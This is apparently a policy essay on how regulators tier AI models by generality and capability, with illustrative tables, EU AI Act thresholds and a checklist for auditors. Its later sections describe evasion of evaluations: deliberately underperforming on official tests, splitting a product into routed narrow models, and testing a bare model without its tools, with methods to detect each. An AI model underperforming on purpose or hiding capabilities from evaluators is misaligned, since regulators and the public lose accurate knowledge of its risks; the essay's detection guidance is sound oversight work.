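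None of these versions has a threshold for generality, but breadth still matters where it contributes to a particular harm. OpenAI's "high" level for biology, for example, applies to models that give meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to create a known threat. A model that can explain the science, plan the work and correct mistakes is more likely to reach that level than one that only designs sequences.

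This avoids the institute's problem with the pathogen program, because the program would face strict safeguards for its one dangerous skill. But somebody has to list the harms in advance, and companies disagree about which harms belong on the list. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in the same 2025 version of its framework, a few months before Google DeepMind added manipulation.

The EU combines the two approaches. Generality determines which models the systemic-risk rules can cover, and the assessments then concentrate on particular harms. Röttger and colleagues note that the third draft of the EU's code of practice for developers singled out four types of systemic risk, all arising from frontier capabilities, and treated risks such as discrimination as secondary. Under this system, if the regulator wrongly classifies a narrow model as general-purpose, the developer has extra paperwork,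 plus testing if the model passes the second threshold. But a general model may never undergo those tests if the regulator wrongly classifies it as narrow.

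## Choosing and checking a tiering rule

A regulator can include generality in a tiering rule in several ways, or leave it out. Each of the four options below depends on an assumption about how breadth affects risk.

| Rule | How it sets the tier | What it assumes about breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | By the system's level in each dangerous domain, ignoring generality | Breadth adds no risk beyond the skills that the tests cover |
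| Gate | Only systems above a minimum breadth can enter the strict tier, and capability decides which of them do | Narrow systems aren't dangerous enough to matter, or other laws deal with them |
| Factor | Breadth counts alongside capability and other properties | Breadth adds risk at every level of skill and can make up for a lack of it |
| Testing | Breadth decides how many kinds of harm to test, and the results decide the tier | Breadth makes dangers harder to find but doesn't make a known danger worse |

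The large AI companies' safety frameworks come close to the peak rule. The Future of Life Institute's tiers use a factor rule with equal weights, and the EU combines a gate (the general-purpose category) with a factor rule (the criteria for systemic risk).

The EU also expects a single threshold to predict several things. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the AI Act, says thresholds should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". If training compute correlated at 0.9 with both generality and capability, those two would have to correlate with each other at 0.62 or more (0.9² − 0.19). One number can therefore predict both well only if broad systems also tend to be capable, which is true of language models but not of AI as a whole.

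### Five systems under four rules

The next table applies simple versions of the rules to five systems. The hazard level is a system's highest score, from 0 to 5, in any dangerous domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. Breadth is how many of ten kinds of task the system does acceptably. All scores are illustrative, and the 4 for the biological design model isn't a judgement of any real product.

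The peak rule puts a system in the strict tier if its hazard level is at least 3. The gate rule also requires a breadth of at least 5. The factor rule adds half the breadth to the hazard level and requires a total of at least 5. The testing rule requires two hazard tests for each kind of task the system can do, and a result of 3 or more on any test puts the system in the strict tier.

The last system is a set of narrow models joined by a router, a program that sends each request to the most suitable model. The table treats the set as one system.

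| System | Hazard | Breadth | Peak | Gate | Factor | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 1 | 1 | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary (1.5) | Ordinary, 2 tests |
| GPT-3 | 1 | 8 | Ordinary | Ordinary | Strict (5) | Ordinary, 16 tests |
| Leading language model, late 2026 | 4 | 9 | Strict | Strict | Strict (8.5) | Strict, 18 tests |
| Biological design model | 4 | 1 | Strict | Ordinary | Ordinary (4.5) | Strict, 2 tests |
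| Narrow models with a router | 3 | 8 | Strict | Strict | Strict (7) | Strict, 16 tests |

The rules agree on the leading language model because it is both broad and hazardous. They also agree on AlphaFold, but only because the peak rule here is based on dangerous domains. If it were based on the system's strongest domain instead, AlphaFold would be in the strict tier, and the biologists who use it would face delays and paperwork.

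The most serious disagreement is over the biological design model. The gate and factor rules leave it in the ordinary tier, and if that is a mistake, the harm would fall on the people a pathogen could reach, not on the developer. But applying strict rules to a harmless model would slow vaccine research. The EU has partly anticipated this problem. Annex XIII, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs that the Commission should consider, but it applies only to general-purpose models.

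Only the factor rule puts GPT-3 in the strict tier. Its developer would have to pay for safeguards against dangers the model can't pose, and so would its customers if the developer passed on the cost. The problem is the rule's weights. If each kind of task adds more than about 0.43 points, GPT-3 scores higher than the biological design model, so any threshold that puts the biological design model in the strict tier also puts GPT-3 there. With 0.25 points per kind of task and a threshold of 4, the factor rule would agree with the peak rule on all five systems. A regulator could choose such weights after seeing the cases, but couldn't be sure they would suit the next system.

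With an expert-level pass mark, GPT-3's breadth would be 0, and even the original factor rule would leave it in the ordinary tier.

The tier in the router case depends on what the assessor tests. Suppose each narrow model does only one kind of task and is at or below hazard level 2. If the assessor tests the models one at a time, every rule puts them all in the ordinary tier. The operator then avoids the cost of safeguards, and the public bears the risk. The firms that made the models may also get the blame for a combination they never saw.

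The peak and testing rules give the same tiers in this table, but they differ when a broad model has a dangerous skill that isn't on the regulator's standard list. If the list covers only biology and cyberattacks, the peak rule will miss a model that is exceptionally good at manipulating people, while the testing rule would probably have required a test related to persuasion. But assessors can only run tests that someone has written, so a very broad model also needs open-ended probing by people trying to make it do harm.

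The testing rule is also less sensitive to errors in the breadth score. If an assessor scores a model's breadth at 4 instead of 5, the gate rule exempts the model, while the testing rule drops two tests. This is a strong argument for the testing rule, because breadth scores depend so much on the choice of domains.

Its drawback is the workload. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 models that used more than 10²³ FLOP, and another 126 that may have. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. Developers would run most of the tests themselves, but a unit that size couldn't check thousands of results closely. A quick first screen is therefore hard to avoid. Compute could serve as that screen for language models, if a separate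 question, such as whether the training data included pathogen genomes, catches the narrow models that compute would miss.

### Splitting a product into narrow parts

A developer can avoid a generality threshold by selling one broad product as several narrow ones. Suppose a company trains ten models from scratch, one for contracts, one for code, one for chemistry and so on, using 9 × 10²² FLOP for each. Every model stays below the EU's line of 10²³ FLOP for general-purpose models, although together they used 9 × 10²³. If a router sent each request to the relevant model, customers would experience the ten as a single assistant.

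The European Commission has blocked the easiest version of this. Under its guidelines, anything a developer does to its own model after the main training run counts as part of the same model, so ten fine-tuned copies of one base model would count as one model. If a developer merges the weights of several models, the compute used to train them counts towards the systemic-risk threshold. But the passage on merging doesn't mention routers, which leave the weights separate.

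An auditor can detect splitting by using the product as a customer would and giving it tasks that need several of its parts, such as reading a chemistry paper and then writing software to control the equipment. If the product completes tasks that none of its parts can do alone, the auditor should assess it as a whole. Logs that show one request passing through several models are also a sign of splitting.

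This check could also give the wrong result. An online shop may use separate models for search, translation and fraud detection, connected by software, but its customers can't direct them to a new task. A rule for bundles should therefore apply only where users can choose what the combination does.

### Measuring a model without its tools

A company may submit a bare model for testing and then sell it with web search, a code interpreter and long-term memory. The setup can greatly affect a model's scores, as the two sets of ARC-AGI-3 results showed.

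The European Commission acknowledges that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through scaffolding, which is software that guides a model through a task or coordinates several copies of it. Annex XIII also includes the tools a model can access. AI agents rely heavily on both scaffolding and tools. The Commission has called its regulatory thinking on agents preliminary, although it has sought outside help with evaluating their safety.

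To detect this problem, an auditor can run the same tests on the bare model and on the product with every feature switched on, and publish both results. The tier should normally be based on the product's result. If anyone can download the model's weights, the auditor should also test it with common public tools, since the developer can't control which tools users attach. Between audits, the clearest warning is a customer account or incident report of the product doing a task that the tested version couldn't do.

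### Deliberate underperformance

A developer may also want its model to fail, but the penalties for getting caught have grown since August. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

A score well below chance can reveal crude cheating. On 200 questions with four options each, a model guessing at random should get about 50 right. It would get 30 or fewer less than once in a thousand attempts, so such a score suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. Before drawing that conclusion, the auditor should rule out refusals and answers in the wrong format.

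A more careful developer would make the model's official score mediocre instead. The auditor can check for this by comparing that score with the public product's score on new questions of the same difficulty. If each test has 200 questions and the model scores 60% in the official test but 72% through an ordinary customer account, chance would produce so large a gap only about once in a hundred comparisons. Both tests must use the same settings, because a model given less time to reason can score much lower even if nobody has weakened it deliberately.

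Another check is to briefly train a copy of the model on a few examples from the weak domain. If its score there rises far more than a comparable model's, the skill was probably already present. This check requires access to the weights or to the developer's training service, so a regulator should secure that access before any dispute.

### When a modified model counts as new

A model can also change after classification. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes ways to measure how far a modified model's behaviour has moved from the original's. It sets no threshold for when the model becomes new, because the researchers consider that choice one for policymakers.

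Their preferred method compares ability profiles. Testers measure both versions in the four domains of the JRC procedure for general-purpose models, and add up the absolute changes:

d = Σ |original score − modified score|

An alternative is to take only the largest change in any domain. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the sum because it covers every domain and keeps track of gradual change. If two successive updates each raise a score by 1, the total distance is 2. The following examples, also illustrative, start from a model that scores 5 in all four domains.

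| Modification | New profile | Sum of changes | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses most of one domain | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Becomes weaker everywhere | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Becomes stronger everywhere | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Learns advanced virology | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |

The sum doesn't show whether a model lost breadth or capability, or whether it declined or improved. If a hospital compresses a model to run on its own computers and every ability drops a little, the hospital could become responsible for a "new" model that is less dangerous than the old one. The virology model counts as unchanged because none of the four domains covers knowledge. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect only a minor loss of sensitivity from using four domains instead of a longer list, but the four domains would miss this kind of change entirely.

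Their other method compares individual answers. It uses an index called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that two independent models would reach by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions get 80% of a set of four-option questions right. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would give the same answer 65% of the time (0.8² for shared right answers, plus 0.2²/3 for shared wrong ones). CAPA is 0.71 if the two versions agree on 90% of the questions, and 0.13 if they agree on 70%.

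Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because general-purpose models are defined by a wide range of tasks, and a comparison of answers depends heavily on the questions. For risk tiers, that dependence can be an advantage, because a set of biology questions would expose the virology model at once. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that fine-tuning could make a model highly proficient in knowledge relevant to weapons and so affect its systemic-risk status, but they leave that question aside. A regulator would need profiles to show changes in breadth and targeted questions to show changes in hazard.

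Under both methods, new prompts or tools don't count as a change to the model because they don't alter its weights. That makes sense for deciding whether a model is new, but a product's tier has to take prompts and tools into account.

### Estimating change from compute

Testing every modified model would be expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, such as the compute or data used in a modification. The effect of a given amount of compute depends on the method, and adding a skill is much harder than removing one. They therefore propose experiments for each common method. For example, researchers could compress several models to different degrees, measure how much each profile changes, and set a limit on compression only if the degree of compression predicts the change well.

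The EU's rule for modified models, which sets a limit of a third of the original training compute, is a proxy of this kind. The Commission says the test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", and it expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to do so. It offers no experiments to support this expectation, and it says few modifications currently reach the limit.

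For the largest models, the limit is very high. A third of the compute used to train Llama-3.1-405B is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold at which a new model is presumed to be a systemic risk. Modifications can also accumulate. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, they nearly double the total without any of them exceeding the limit.

The limit can also be too low. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a company that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original developer used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but kept the figure secret, the company becomes a provider at about a thirtieth of the compute it would otherwise need. For most models the consequences are mild, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the company has to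 document only its own changes. But a company that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for that tier.

A system can move to a stricter tier without any change to the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a system repurposed for a high-risk use. Such moves are harder to spot with general-purpose models and agents, because their intended purpose is less clear.

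Regulators can detect most of these changes with a short, secret set of questions on breadth and on each serious hazard. They would run it on every major release and on the most popular modified versions. A change in scores larger than the normal variation between repeated runs would trigger a full test.

### Scores close to the line

Any threshold will have models just above and below it, and the measurements are rarely precise enough to separate them. Even compute figures are uncertain. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the systemic-risk threshold.

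For test scores, the regulator should decide in advance whether it is worse to wrongly include a model or to wrongly exclude one. GPT-4o averaged 3.90 in the JRC study, just below the suggested threshold of 4.0. If the standard error is 0.15, the test is otherwise sound, and no true score was more likely than another beforehand, there is about a 25% chance that GPT-4o's true score is above 4.0. A regulator who considers the two mistakes equally bad would exclude it. One who considers wrongful exclusion ten times as bad should include any model with more than a 1 in 11 chance of a true score above 4.0, which here means any model that scores above 3.80.

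Adding questions also helps, but halving the standard error takes about four times as many. It is usually better to concentrate the extra testing on the few models near the tier boundary than to spread it evenly.

### A checklist for regulators and auditors

1. Write down which harms the tier is meant to prevent, and whether breadth is supposed to make them more likely or only harder to find.
2. Test every system for the hazards in its own field, however narrow it is.
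3. Fix the task list, the domains, the pass marks and the method of combining scores before seeing any results.
4. Test the product as customers receive it, including its tools and any other models it calls, and then test the bare model.
5. Report the score in each domain next to the total, so that readers can distinguish a narrow expert from a mediocre generalist.
6. Give a margin of error that covers different questions, settings and repeated runs. Recalculate the result with other reasonable domain weights, and say whether the tier changes.
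7. For a model near the line, apply the cautious tier provisionally, run more tests by a fixed date, and let the developer contest the outcome.
8. Look for below-chance scores, gaps between official and public results, and bundles of narrow models that work as one.
9. Retest after any large change in tools, training or use. The Commission already requires a developer that has won an exemption from the systemic-risk tier to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.
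10. Review the tests every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend for benchmarks of high-impact capabilities, with experts from several disciplines overseeing the choice. Replace tests that the leading models have nearly mastered, but keep some secret questions the same so that scores remain comparable over time.
11. Review the threshold itself whenever a system in the ordinary tier causes serious harm, or when most systems in the strict tier repeatedly show no dangerous ability.
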